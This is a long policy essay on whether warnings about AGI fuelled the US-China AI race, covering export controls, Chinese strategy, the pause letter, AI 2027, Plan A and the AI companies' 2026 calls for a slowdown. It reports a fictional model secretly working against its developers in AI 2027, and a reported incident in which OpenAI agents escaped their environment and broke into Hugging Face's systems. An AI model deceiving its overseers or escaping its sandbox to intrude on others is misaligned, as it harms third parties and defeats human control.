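Several of Donald Trump's officials rejected the belief in AGI but continued the AI race, so his return to office gives a rough test of how much that belief mattered. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration began its 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

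Once AGI was no longer the goal of the race, officials needed another way to define winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology instead of China's. This definition gave the government a reason to sell chips abroad. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, data storage and models. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

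The change suggests that belief in AGI did more to shape the chip controls than to create the race. Selling chips to a rival is reckless if AI might soon give it permanent dominance, but refusing to sell them looks self-defeating if AI is a product like any other. This evidence is imperfect, because Nvidia had a great deal of revenue at stake and lobbied hard against the controls. The Trump administration also banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules, in April 2025 before reversing the ban.

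AI companies and investors also used the race with China to argue for the domestic policies they wanted. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047 because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, an opponent of the AI safety community, has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China will achieve global dominance with it. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race and argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

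*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "deregulation sacrifice", in which politicians give up rules at home to compete with rivals abroad. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more of the responsibility on government officials and pundits who framed AI as a national security issue.

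These people would probably have promoted a race with China, as Zuckerberg did in 2018, even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence. The AI safety community probably contributed the idea that the race would end and the loser could never catch up. Companies that wanted contracts or fewer rules could then use that idea to argue that the stakes were higher, without accepting that superintelligence was dangerous.

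### What China seems to be aiming for

Most of the evidence about official policy suggests that Beijing isn't trying to build AGI first, though if it is, the people who warned about it deserve credit instead of blame. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only as something for which China will "explore development paths".

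In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They found no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. The government also had not moved to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national attempt at AGI along American lines would require. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body that can act in the physical world.

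In April 2026 Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $160 billion each, or some nine times Alibaba's yearly average. Chan said that if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

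Other evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and companies can race without instructions from Beijing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that the government considers their work unusually important.

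The newest evidence is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The report found that American businesses already use these models widely because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best ones. It concluded that China distributes them, with state money and support, to make other countries dependent, and it compared them to the Huawei equipment that American phone companies later had to remove. Its annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force is hard to reconcile with Triolo's 2025 claim that China's leading AI developers had little or no connection to the military.

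The committee also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that this is a serious problem but says it can't fully explain what Chinese companies have achieved, because there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model and American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese papers.

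Most of this shows the Chinese state competing hard for customers, data and independence from American suppliers. It could do all of this without expecting AGI, and giving away models would be an odd strategy for a government that thought the first to build AGI would rule the world. This could change quickly, however, because China already has capable companies and its government could decide to treat AI as a weapon instead of a general-purpose technology like electricity.

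Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips and too little capital to justify betting on sheer computing power to reach AGI. If so, American export controls on chips are part of the reason China isn't racing. Critics of the controls cite China's modest aims as evidence that the controls were unnecessary, but supporters can argue that those aims show the controls worked.

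### Why racing could leave both countries worse off

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would be against each country's interest even if its rival were willing to race. Only one side could win, and the United States can't be sure it would. The race could start a war before either side won. The winner might also lose control of the superintelligence it had built, in which case neither country would benefit.

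Their argument about war depends only partly on superintelligence. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but they can't easily measure what an AI system can do, so two governments may both believe they are ahead. A secret cyberattack could leave one of them weaker than it knows. A country that fears falling behind may also hand more decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to launch a retaliatory strike.

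Triolo also raises the risk to Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that American companies were close to AGI and needed Taiwanese chips to build it, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't have.

These arguments are less likely to persuade an official who trusts American engineers to control AGI. An official who thinks AGI is far off has no reason to race for it or negotiate about it.

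American talk of a race may also have made caution harder to defend in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House released its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how a forecast that the other side will race could come true, as in the first two-player game described earlier. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) raises the same worry about self-fulfilling language. It includes contributions from a Cambridge project directed by Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy.

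### Export controls as a way to buy time

People who fear AI can support chip controls without wanting a race. If China is short of chips, American developers have a longer lead and can use more of it to work on safety. The controls can also be seen as closer to arms control than to an arms race. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called them "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips.

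The controls have caused trouble for Chinese companies. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chan told Congress that the controls were one reason Chinese laboratories lacked computing power.

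Whether a longer lead over China makes anyone safer depends on how the leader uses it. Suppose the leading American company could build a dangerous AI in 24 months, its closest American rival in 27 and the best Chinese company in 30. Controls that delayed the Chinese company by a year would increase America's lead over China from 6 months to 18. But the leading company could still pause for only three months before its American rival overtook it. The extra year helps only if something, such as a law, makes both American companies wait.

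Critics think the most real AGI race is between American companies. If an administration restricts chip exports to gain time but also removes rules at home to speed up development, it uses up that time as it gains it.

US chip export controls may also delay China by less than a year, or lose their effect. Phenomenal World argues that they are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities, and that it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. DeepSeek's success doesn't settle whether the controls worked, because nobody knows what it would have built with more chips.

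Enforcement is weak too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot smuggling through other countries, and stop banned customers from renting the same computing power over the internet, but provide none of these abilities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes methods the government could introduce within about a year. Some would confirm where chips are, and others would confirm who has them and how they are being used. Because the agency in charge has few staff, exporters and outside auditors would do much of the work.

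Avellar and Grunewald add that the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement on AI. If they are right, a policy designed to hold China back could give both countries the means to slow down together. But China would have to agree to inspections that were first developed for use against it, and it may be reluctant to.

### Washington restrains American companies

A government that thinks AI is vital to national security may also slow its own companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity* explains that although Trump had rescinded Biden's framework, the laws that let a government restrict AI exports were still in force.

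An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that the government did not intend to license models. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the combined effect as licensing in practice.

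People in the AI safety community had spent years asking for the power to stop a dangerous AI release. An administration that had promised to remove barriers to AI gave them a version of it, and national security arguments made this possible. This is the best evidence that treating AI as a national security issue can lead to restraint as well as faster development.

The export licence requirement was a narrow restraint. The models were unavailable for 19 days, and requiring a licence to export a finished model does not stop its developer from training the next one. A government that wants to win a race has good reason to keep a powerful model from foreigners while using it at home. The requirement also applied to allies, and Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, says it shocked Europe. An entente of democracies would be hard to hold together if its leading member could cut the others off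 without warning.

The motive is hard to judge because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon accepted the company's ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 it asked to use the model for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Information reported that as of early November the administration was also refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials use their early access to look for dangers, military advantages or both.

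## Warnings that called for a slowdown

Aschenbrenner told the United States to win the race. Others who thought powerful AI was near asked everyone to slow down, and their warnings are a harder test of the claim that the safety community sped up the race. If these warnings also sped it up, the problem is drawing attention to AGI, whatever advice comes with it.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

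In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. The letter asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The institute thought an out-of-control race was under way but assumed that people could stop it, though no leading company paused.

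Elon Musk signed the letter, and that July he announced xAI, his own company for building advanced AI. The letter can't have given him the idea, because he had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before it came out. He may have wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up, or he may have reasoned, as he did in 2015, that AI was coming and that someone he trusted should build it. In either case, he gave up nothing by signing, because the letter couldn't be enforced.

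In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it, which they could do easily because it contained no call for anyone to stop. A person could agree with every word and conclude either that the world should ban AGI or that a careful company should hurry to build it first.

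Its clearest effects were on regulation. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. The center also helped draft SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed. Bareis and colleagues disapprove of this influence. They reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, found many bold claims with little support, and argue that alarming talk wins its promoters attention, political power and venture capital. If they are right about venture capital, even a plea for caution could help fund more AI. But they cite other writers for that claim, and their review examined the papers' arguments and did not track investment.

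### AI 2027 and its two endings

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research during 2027. Its staff then find signs that their best model is secretly working against them, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

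In the "Race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and humanity dies out. In the "Slowdown" ending, the committee shuts the model down, returns to systems whose reasoning people can read, and eventually gets a superintelligence that obeys it. Life becomes "unimaginably amazing in almost every way" (quoted in Lindsay, 2025, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*), but a handful of people control the technology responsible. The slowdown lasts only months, and even this happier ending depends on winning the race, since the government first gives the leading company its American rivals' computing power to keep it ahead of China.

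The project said it aimed to predict accurately and hoped to start a debate about how to steer towards something better. It didn't recommend either ending. Its story also presents the case for racing as the characters' view, saying that "in their eyes" the officials must continue or lose catastrophically to China. A reader who already feared China could easily miss that qualification.

Vice President JD Vance is the most powerful known reader of *AI 2027*. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The fictional committee in the scenario's "Race" ending reasons similarly. But Vance had already told a Paris summit that February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future. The scenario seems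 to have made him take the danger more seriously without changing his view of the race.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their forecasts more than once. Most of them already expected AGI somewhat later than 2027 when they published, and by that November Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028; the story's date for automated research was 2027. These dates aren't all for the same milestone, but he seems to have moved his forecast later and then partly back.

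The title gave only the earliest of these dates. A deadline that close may frighten a government into negotiating or convince it that there is no time to do so.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote at the time that a moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide". In September 2025 he and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

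In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, but they treat building it as a choice, as the "if" in the title suggests. They also reject the idea that the winner would gain a decisive prize, since the winner would die with everybody else. In the simple game described earlier, an official who believed them would gain nothing by racing, even if he were sure that his rival would race.

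In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty to monitor advanced chips. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient AI and, as a last resort, have governments destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

The book became a bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed it. Yudkowsky and Soares invited readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others made the same pledge. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reports that a smaller "Stop the AI Race" march took place in San Francisco in July 2026, though there is no evidence that the book inspired it.

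Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced two founders of OpenAI, but no well-known AI company traces its founding to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom gave readers hope that whoever solved the control problem might secure a wonderful future. Yudkowsky and Soares offer builders no such hope, so Altman's joke about Yudkowsky speeding up AGI would be harder to make about their book. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because most billionaires who wanted an AI company already had one by the time the book came out in 2025.

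### AI 2040 and the proposed deal with China

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls this Plan A.

Axios' *First look* (2026) said the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. That makes the plan sound more fatalistic than it is, because Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. He mainly takes it as given that the two governments will distrust each other.

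The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the huge amounts of electricity that data centres use. The group thinks they could find 98.5% of them.
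3. All these chips go into data centres that the other side can inspect.
4. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They use those systems to work on alignment.

Alexander also gives three reasons the group doesn't want to go much slower. Agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence in a little over a decade. If chips and algorithms keep improving, a dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors can't find it.

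A long pause would also build up an overhang. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal broke down, developers might resume with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had when they stopped. He proposes that both countries destroy the data centres built since the deal. Supporters of faster progress had cited the overhang as a reason not to slow down, but he treats it as a problem that a treaty could solve.

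The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. These figures imply only a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Axios it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Alexander hopes that a government facing a crisis will use whatever plan is ready.

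### Does planning for a race encourage one?

The AI Futures Project paid one of its consultants to publish his objections alongside the scenario. He thinks the group makes the same mistake as much of the AI safety community. Because the United States and China seem, in the abstract, to have reasons to race, the group assumes they eventually will and then looks for ways to make the race safer. In his view, this approach treats racing as the default and makes trust look naive.

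He forecasts that AI will disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence arrives. Republicans and Democrats will each fear what the other could do with it, and Chinese leaders will worry about keeping control of their population. He expects these fears to make both governments cautious. He points out that even during the Cold War, Americans spent much of their energy on conflicts at home and could have raced much harder against the Soviet Union.

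He compares the group to the mathematician John von Neumann, who is said to have favoured a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Von Neumann reasoned that the two powers couldn't coexist, yet they managed to. The comparison is harsh, since Kokotajlo is proposing a treaty and von Neumann wanted a war, but both assumed the other side would act in the worst way it could.

The consultant also complains that readers can't distinguish what the group wants from what it thinks it can get. The scenario describes "five centuries in five years" of progress during the supposed slowdown, which is faster than almost anyone has asked for. If even the people most worried about AI appear to want that, a politician who proposes something slower may look extreme.

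The group replies that a deal shouldn't depend on trust, because if the two countries don't trust each other, a deal without inspections would fail at the first rumour of cheating. Even if they do trust each other, inspections would cost them little. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data centre. Alexander thinks China would agree because it is behind and an enforced tie is better than losing. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi answers complaints like the consultant's by saying that the scenario has "roughly the right amount of talking like this is a race".

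The case for inspections seems sound. In Katzke and Futerman's model, a country should hold back if it sees even a modest chance that its rival will too, and inspections raise that chance. The consultant worries about people who never reach the part about inspections. They may remember only that experts expect a race with China, a forecast that can make a race more likely.

Kokotajlo has since moved towards the consultant's position, though for a different reason. Within three weeks of publishing the plan, he said that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

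### The companies' appeals of September 2026

In September 2026, some of the people building AI asked for the race to slow. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who had grasped the stakes. He believed that no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios links his fears to an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work in response.

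Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown that Saturday, the 12th. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Amodei had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety wasn't enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. Earlier in the year he had asked for binding tests but not a general slowdown. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him within hours. It was Musk's second such appeal in three and a half years, and he was still increasing his spending on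 AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he was speaking at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart and also said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

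Bessent combined the replaceability argument with the belief in a decisive prize, which makes him hard to persuade, as the first game described earlier shows. Holding back is worth 4*q*, where *q* is the chance that the rival holds back too, and racing is worth 1 + 2*q*. If we subtract *d* from the value of racing to account for the danger it creates, restraint is better when *d* is greater than 1 − 2*q*. An official who gives China a 40% chance of holding back would prefer restraint if he put *d* above 0.2, but one who is certain that China will race would have to put it above 1, five times as high. Warnings about the technology alone may therefore fail with someone like Bessent, who would also need a reason to change his mind about China.

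Most of the evidence described earlier suggests that Beijing isn't trying to build AGI first, and if Kokotajlo is right that China depends on American progress, an American pause would slow both countries. But Bessent could reply that Chinese companies do want AGI and that an American pause would give them time to catch up.

Some people doubted that the AI companies meant what they said. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies had long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Pachocki's warning also came at an awkward time, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and on the same day it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". A year earlier, Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, had argued that dreams of paradise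 and nightmares of apocalypse both help sell AI.

Advertising doesn't explain Coxon's resignation, though, and a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to ask rivals and governments to restrain it. Both self-interest and fear could have motivated the warnings. A slowdown that applied to everyone would protect the leading companies' position as well as the public, so none of them had much to gain by slowing down alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

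The two governments then took modest steps. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House that month on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In October Bessent criticised "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). By November he was promoting a new dialogue with China on superintelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

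None of this slows anyone down, but officials who tell each other about accidents and compare tests may become less certain that the other side will never hold back. Bessent based his refusal on that certainty.

### Whether silence would have been safer

One commenter on the community's record suspects that drawing attention to AGI will always lead some people to race towards it, either because they don't believe the danger or because they decide that winning is the best way to influence safety. If so, he says, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no better way to warn people.

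Voters and legislators can't restrain a technology whose dangers nobody has explained to them. Silence about those dangers also wouldn't have stopped people such as Hassabis, who wanted AGI for other reasons. Silence works best when very few people know an idea, and even then others may find it, as they did with chain-of-thought prompting.

Another commenter asked how far people who fear AI should go. He thought they should not refuse to use ChatGPT, or dismiss superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting the investment bubble. He reasoned that someone who believes superintelligence is coming would have to lie to call it hype, and would be hard to believe later.

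One reply recommended a simple rule, "normal five-year-old level ethics", under which people should say true and important things, not hide their views for strategic reasons, and not speed up capabilities or found companies that do. Yudkowsky and Soares could publish their book under this rule, and Musk could sign the pause letter but not start xAI. The rule doesn't depend on a forecast of what rivals will do, so believing that AGI is inevitable doesn't exempt anyone from it.

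Being truthful doesn't remove the temptation, because an author still can't choose his readers. But a warning probably tempts fewer of them if its author says, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the winner would die too. People also disagree about what the rule forbids. For example, an alignment researcher who joins a frontier company may sincerely believe that she isn't speeding anything up. One defender of fixed rules answers that a community that has publicly adopted a rule will find it harder to make exceptions later, whereas someone who weighs the consequences afresh each time can always find a reason to join the AGI company.

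Warnings also seem to have created pressure to slow down. In recent American polls, most adults said AI is developing too fast, and many said they worry it could threaten human survival.

Polls don't show where people got these opinions. Much of the opposition to data centres, which state lawmakers are restricting at a record pace, is about electricity bills, water and noise. Those complaints don't explain the fear of extinction. Some of that fear must come from films, and some from people who have spent years saying that AI could kill everyone.

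Warnings about AI probably now do less to tempt people into building it, and more to create pressure for a slowdown, than they once did. When Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, few laboratories were trying to build AGI, and a single rich reader could start another. By 2026 most people with enough money to build AGI were already trying, so a new warning could draw in fewer of them and persuade a much larger public.

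## Would the race have happened anyway?

Google had most of what it needed to build large language models before OpenAI built any. In 2017, eight Google researchers trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, a neural network design that can process all the words of a passage at once, so it makes good use of thousands of chips. OpenAI could use the design because it was public, and the T in GPT stands for "transformer". Google Brain also had more than 150 times as many graphics chips as OpenAI, by Ilya Sutskever's estimate that year.

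Many of the people who built the big companies' AI labs didn't fear the technology. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said that worrying about dangerous AI was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Yann LeCun, who set up Facebook's lab, was just as dismissive. Their employers wanted better search results, advertisements and translations, and could pay for research out of profits. Without the safety community, DeepMind might not have had its first investor and OpenAI probably wouldn't have been founded, but the transformer, the chips and the customers would still have existed.

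Companies with less interest in safety also caught up quickly once they knew what to build. An index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *did the alignment community underestimate its power* (a 2026 reply to Richard Ngo), put Meta's best model one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024 and xAI's Grok 4 level with OpenAI's o3 a year later. Scott Alexander had described the same pattern in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months, and that small start-ups soon matched its image generator.

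A careful company therefore couldn't have stayed far ahead for long. But Meta followed others who had already shown that the work could be profitable, so its entry is little evidence of whether it would have gone first. And xAI is a poor example of a company outside the community's influence, because Elon Musk had feared AI for years before he founded it.

### Could it only have come from OpenAI?

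Karen Hao disagrees in *Empire of AI*. She writes that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable", and attributes it to the company's billionaire founders, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. In her view, the enormous cost of its models and the race to scale them up "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did". DeepMind's biographer Sebastian Mallaby is less absolute, but he calls the scaling up of GPT-2 "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race".

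In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes both writers because they noticed that safety arguments had backfired, but he thinks Hao goes too far and doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. If computing keeps getting cheaper, he argues, someone will eventually be able to afford a large language model without a billionaire's help.

How long "eventually" would have taken depends on how much other people were willing to pay. Suppose the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and a language model costs $10 million to train in 2020. A company willing to risk $10 million on an unproven idea can train it in 2020. One willing to risk only $2.5 million has to wait until 2025, and a university department with $625,000 has to wait until 2030. Better algorithms would shorten these waits. Ngo is right that the waits would end, but five years would have mattered a great deal to people who thought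 they needed more time to work on alignment.

Ngo also answers a slightly different claim from Hao's. He denies that only OpenAI could have produced language models, while she is writing about their cost and the race to make them bigger. Cheaper chips explain why more people could afford to train a model like GPT-3, but not why several companies decided at about the same time to spend as much as they could on much larger ones.

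Ngo's own history partly supports Hao. In 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that scaling up existing methods might produce AGI in about six years, and Ngo thinks almost nobody there except Shane Legg was sympathetic. DeepMind's senior scientists paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2, and Google's leaders later turned down Jeff Dean's proposal for one giant model. So the organisations with the most computing power were slow to use it in the way that turned out to work.

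But if OpenAI had never existed, its researchers would still have worked somewhere. Sutskever, who left Google to join it, might have stayed and argued for bigger language models there, with access to far more chips. He might have persuaded Google or been ignored like Dean. Hao's claim holds only if nobody else with Sutskever's convictions would have found a sponsor. That seems unlikely in a field whose main ideas were public, though a delay of some years is quite plausible.

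Estimates of that delay differ widely, partly because people imagined different changes to history. Paul Christiano guessed one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and Oliver Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Remmelt Ellen's estimate was "at least a few years" if OpenAI had not existed. All three could be roughly right, since a company that has already trained the models and published the methods can't undo much by holding back one product.

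### Whether money followed forecasts or products

If predictions of AGI caused the race, investors should have reacted to the predictions. If commercial demand caused it, they should have waited for something to sell. The record since 2014 looks like this:

| | Forecasts and warnings | Products and results | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2014–2015** | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; Altman's email to Musk | Little that the public could use | Google buys DeepMind for $400 million or more; donors pledge $1 billion to OpenAI |
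| **2018–2020** | Dario Amodei and Leike expect AGI by the mid-2020s | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| **2022–2023** | The pause letter and the extinction statement | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Google's "code red"; Nvidia's sales of AI chips jump |
| **2024–2026** | *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* | AI agents that do long tasks alone | Four technology companies plan to spend $650 billion in a year |

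Some early funders did back AGI research because they thought AGI was coming and would be dangerous. Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy paid for it when there were no products to sell, though the sums were small by later standards.

Bigger investors wanted to see something work. In about 2018, Amodei circulated a long document inside OpenAI arguing that a "big blob of compute" would be enough, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone outside the company. Bill Gates became comfortable with Microsoft's investment after a demonstration of GPT-2. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was roughly $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose to about $230 billion in 2024. The total stayed flat in 2023 even though all four bought more AI chips, because Amazon was building fewer warehouses. The four companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, nearly three times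 the 2024 figure.

Forecasts also changed in response to products. Alexander reported that in 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023, when he wrote, a few months after ChatGPT's release, they expected it in 2031. He suspected they had overreacted. The boom had started before they made the 2031 forecast, so it would be odd to blame the forecast for it.

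The order of events suggests that commercial demand caused the largest investments. Technology companies had already started to raise their budgets when Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2024, so the essay at most encouraged them.

The community's beliefs may still have mattered, because people who had acted on early forecasts paid for and built the products that later attracted everyone else. Their spending could have been necessary for the race even if it was much smaller than the investment that followed. The fact that most of the money came later doesn't show who started the race, and the dates can't show how soon another company would have produced something as popular as ChatGPT. The companies' plans for 2026 also rely on a forecast, though it concerns how many people will pay for AI in 2028 or 2030 rather than when machines will outthink people.

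### Five groups, two months each

In a hypothetical case, five groups of people who fear AI are each deciding whether to found or join a frontier company. Each calculates that doing so would bring AGI forward by only two months, which seems a small harm compared with the benefit of having careful people there. If all five go ahead and the effects add up, they bring AGI forward by ten months.

The effects may not simply add up. Groups that compete for the same few researchers partly replace one another, so their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, while groups that frighten one another into hurrying have a larger combined effect. To allow for both, let *n* be the number of groups and *k* the number of months that each pair of groups adds to the total, or takes away if *k* is negative. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs (ten for five groups), so AGI arrives 2*n* +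 *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 months early.

| | *k* | AGI comes early by | Delay if one group stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effects add up** | 0 | 10 months | 2 months |
| **Groups partly replace one another** | −½ | 5 months | None |
| **Groups provoke one another** | 1 | 20 months | 6 months |

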